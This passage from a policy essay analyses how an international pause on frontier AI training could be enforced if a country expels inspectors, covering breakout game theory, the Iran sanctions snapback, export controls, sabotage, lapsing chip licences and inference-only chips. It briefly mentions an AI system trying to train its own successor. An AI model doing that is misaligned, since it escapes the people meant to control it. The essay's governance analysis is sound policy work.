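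The host must also expect to gain more from finishing the run than from staying in the agreement, and a government that fears what it would be training may not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a contested race 1.0. In the rule's terms, B is 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and L is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so a breakout is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 68%. Gan admits that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control behind these payoffs. Those values probably matter more than anything else in the calculation, and each government would have to guess the other's.

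### Training again in response

The other side's simplest response is to restart its own training. It can do this without votes or allies, and doing so can deny the violator most of the lead it hoped to gain, but it also ends the pause.

In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in about 12 months, quickly at first because it can learn from the leader's methods, then more slowly as it runs out of things to copy. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the leader has left to act.

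During a pause the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower could close it faster because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement after complying for a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that broke it after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. Monitoring has to improve as this time shrinks, and eventually it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months.

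Gan models secret violations, where the leader loses time both detecting the violation and responding to it. Openly expelling inspectors removes the detection delay but not the response delay. If the leader took one month to arrange a restart, the agreement in Gan's example would hold for 14.8 months. If it took two months, the agreement would hold for 10.9. A government that deliberated for 14 months, as the IAEA's Board did over Iran, would miss even the 12-month window available at the start of the pause.

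Two countries with similar computing power would have even less time. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's main estimate of monitoring costs, they could not sustain an agreement.

The threat to restart training may also not be credible. In one version of the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the rival advance than race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. If governments agreed to a pause because they thought training might kill everyone, they would have trouble convincing each other that they would resume training in response to a violation.

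Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen are more optimistic. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, they point out that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which the losses after an agreement collapses may outweigh any immediate gain from breaking it. This argument depends on governments caring about later rounds, and a government that expected one training run to give it a permanent lead would care much less about them.

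### Making exclusion itself a violation

If the agreement defines shutting out inspectors as a violation, other governments don't have to prove that the host is training anything. They can respond on the first day, which lowers p. The host can also expect some penalty whatever it does next, which raises C.

MIRI's draft treaty requires each party to accept continuous inspection of its declared data centres, so expelling the inspectors would break it. The draft also requires the owner to switch the chips off if the treaty's inspectorate can't get enough assurance about how they are being used. This could help other governments judge the host's intentions, because a violator would have to give up its training run to comply. A host that expelled inspectors for a good reason, such as the risk of an air raid, could shut the site down and lose a few million dollars a day in revenue. At a site with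 100,000 H100s, outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing whether the cooling equipment is running, which is a sign that the chips are on.

Even if the owner switched the chips off, outsiders couldn't confirm it at a small site, and the owner could still move the chips. Someone might well notice the trucks needed to move 100,000 H100s, which would fill about 12,500 ordinary servers.

The main objection is false alarms. If an agreement covered a hundred sites and each had a 5% chance a year of an innocent interruption to inspections, governments would face about five a year. They would soon stop enforcing a rule that required harsh penalties each time, or make excuses for their allies. The early consequences therefore need to be easy to reverse, like a shutdown that ends when the inspectors return.

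Calling it a violation to shut out inspectors doesn't prevent it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding secret violations don't prevent open ones. They rely on diplomacy and economic sanctions to deal with open violations, followed if necessary by measures to disrupt the work.

### Automatic penalties and the Iranian snapback

Governments often fail to impose penalties they have threatened. Suppose a penalty would do 20 units of harm to the host, but the host expects only a 30% chance that it will be imposed. The expected harm is then 6, and in the example with L at 50 the required p is 0.37 instead of 0.47. An automatic penalty is meant to close the gap between the threatened harm and the expected harm.

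The best test of an automatic penalty is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it suspended its sanctions on Iran. Any remaining party to the deal could report significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of the old sanctions as they could block new ones.

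Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, eight weeks after Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions suspended. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 87 days after Iran's law.

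The procedure therefore worked, but it didn't restore full inspections. Iran had signed the Cairo agreement on inspections during the 30-day period, then refused to carry it out once the sanctions returned. This suggests the threat had more influence than the sanctions. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback legally void, and Russia and China said they would not enforce it. The extra cost to Iran was also limited, because American sanctions had already cut off much of its trade. An automatic penalty adds little to C if the host already bears most of it.

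A country also had to decide to start the process. The Europeans did so six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits, and less than two months before their right to do so expired. The United States had tried in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

Even without the six-year wait, 87 days would be too slow for many clusters. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the compute of the smaller run. At a large AI site, the 30-day notice period alone would be a serious problem.

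A reversed veto would matter more in a pause between the United States and China, since each could otherwise block action against itself. But other countries would still have to enforce the penalties, and many would probably refuse to act against one of the world's two largest economies. The penalties most likely to take effect are those the two countries can impose directly on each other.

### Export controls

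The United States could refuse to sell China more AI chips, and other countries in the supply chain could join in. Fithian told Nautilus that a country openly expanding its AI industry would at least slow down if others cut it off, because it would struggle to make everything itself. China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

Export controls mainly raise C, because the host can no longer buy chips. They hardly change p for a short run, because the host already has the chips it needs. A ban imposed on the day the inspectors left would not stop a 29-day run on 100,000 installed H100s. The ban would hurt more over several years, as chips failed and rivals bought better ones, but a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage in a month might accept that harm.

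The number of chips sold before a pause therefore matters more than the threat to stop selling them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that loosened American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them working together could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days.

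Chips also get past existing controls. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that the controls govern sales but don't check where chips end up. In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, who is accused of routing more than $300 million of equipment to China through Malaysia and Singapore. That sum would buy roughly 9,600 H100s at about $31,000 each, although the shipments also included cheaper chips. In an earlier case, prosecutors brought charges in 2025 over exports that allegedly began almost three years before.

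In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine better checks that governments could introduce within about a year to verify a chip's location, user and use. They think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. These checks would make smuggling harder but wouldn't affect chips that the host had bought legally.

Gan's model suggests that protecting know-how may delay a follower more than restricting chips. Hardware controls, modeled as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, lengthen its catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods adds 2.9 months. But in a pause that depended on inspectors reading company files, protecting know-how would conflict with thorough inspection, which could itself spread the methods.

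### Sabotage and force

Sabotage could lower p more than any economic measure, because it can halt a run within days, and force would raise L as well. Scher and colleagues allow for escalation beyond sanctions to disrupt or slow dangerous development. *AI breakout time* says a robust pause would allow "kinetic measures", meaning physical attacks, against particularly harmful actors' data centres, but it doesn't discuss how governments would decide to launch an attack.

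The threat deters the host only if the host believes it. Suppose an attack would leave a run only a 10% chance of finishing, but the host thinks there is only a 25% chance that anyone would attack. The host would then put the run's chance of finishing at about 78%. With B at 100 and C at zero, L would have to be about 340, more than three times the value of finishing, to deter the host.

A war between the United States and China could do that much damage. But it would hurt the attacker too, so the more destructive the threat, the less likely the attacker is to carry it out. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure that the other would treat an attack on a data centre as a limited act. Threats of force are more credible against a small country, though the use of force against Iran also led to the loss of most remaining inspections there.

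Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests it as a response to revoked access but doesn't show that it would work in time. The attacker would need a way into the data centre's systems before the inspectors left. It also couldn't easily tell whether it had destroyed every saved snapshot, and the host might resume the run elsewhere from one that survived.

### Licences that lapse

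Chips could instead need regular permission to keep working. Each chip would hold a signed licence for a set time or number of operations, and would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites designs for offline licensing and for off-switches embedded in chips. If the inspectorate issued the licences, it could respond to an expulsion by not renewing them.

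A lapsing licence is a stronger automatic penalty than snapback because it lowers p directly and doesn't require governments to decide to punish anyone. The licence term has to be short, however, because the host can expel the inspectors just after a renewal.

| Length of licence | What 100,000 H100s could perform before it lapsed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
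| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The host could finish the smaller run under a monthly licence but not a weekly one. Even a daily licence would allow more than three times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Short licences also make mistakes more harmful. If the licensing system failed for a day or was hacked, hospitals and businesses that depended on the chips could lose service. Slowing the chips rather than stopping them would reduce the damage but give a violator more time. As with remote switches, foreign issuers could use the licences to disrupt the host's economy, but licences issued by the host itself would not restrain anyone.

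The largest problem is the chips already in place. An update to their built-in software might add licensing to some of them, but Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install it. A state that had expelled the inspectors could also take the chips apart and try to disable the mechanism. Licences would therefore work best on new chips designed for them, and only once most of the older chips were out of use.

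### Computing within the other side's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would guard against defection by placing new computing within the other side's reach. A data centre might stand in a third country, or the other government might have some means of disabling it. A state that broke the agreement would then risk losing its newest and best chips, which lowers p and raises L.

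This could largely keep the response window in Gan's model from shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing grows. If all the added chips went to places where the other side could shut them down, a violator would have no more usable chips after two years than on the first day. With computing doubling every six months, the chips beyond the other side's reach would by then have fallen to a sixteenth of the total.

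But the older chips would remain, and 100,000 of them could still finish the smaller run in only 29 days. Plan A's timetable partly avoids this problem. As Gan describes it, the two countries would sign in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. By 2035, most chips made before the deal would be obsolete or worn out. A pause that began immediately would not have that advantage.

The arrangement could also make other crises more dangerous. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, either government might disable the other's data centres simply because it could, or because it feared losing its own if it didn't strike first. If both had put a lot of computing where the other could disable it, fear of retaliation might restrain them, but a government with less to lose would have less reason to hold back.

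Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan raised two further doubts. One pointed out that the plan's authors expect the treaty to collapse eventually and so value it mainly for the time it gives safety research to get ahead. By that standard, the pause doesn't have to survive every expulsion of inspectors. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project has warned that AI could progress very fast after an agreement ends if a lot of computing power has gone unused in the meantime. Another reader asked what would happen if somebody discovered an extremely efficient training method that both governments knew about. Each could then use it secretly, without the large data centres that the other could reach.

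### Inference-only chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Some of these chips would have an approved model's weights built into their circuits. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones became available, except for some in internationally governed research centres.

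If a data centre full of inference-only chips lost its inspectors, the host would have no practical way to train a new frontier model there, however long other governments took to respond. No other remedy reduces p as much at the site itself. Holliday told Nautilus that the restriction would apply equally to an AI system trying to train its successor.

Inspectors would still have to watch the factories, and a government could expel them from those too. But it would then have to make the training chips, install them and train a model before it gained anything, which would give others much more time. It would also depend on the same few suppliers, including the one German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. A state that built its own supply chain would escape that constraint, though Fithian thinks building one secretly would be very hard.

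The transition to the new chips would be the most dangerous period, because designing and mass-producing them would take time, and until then the pause would rely on inspecting the old ones. If owners had replaced 90% of the chips at a site of 100,000, the remaining 10,000 would take 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and eight years to complete one of 10²⁷. A host planning to break out would therefore have reason to do so early, or to delay the replacement with technical excuses.

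Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists, and that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips. The count would have to become more accurate as training methods improved. Rahman assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year under a treaty that restricts research. At that rate, about 1,700 old chips could do after ten years what 100,000 could do at the start. Many of the old chips would have failed by then, but an owner who kept spares switched off might still have enough.
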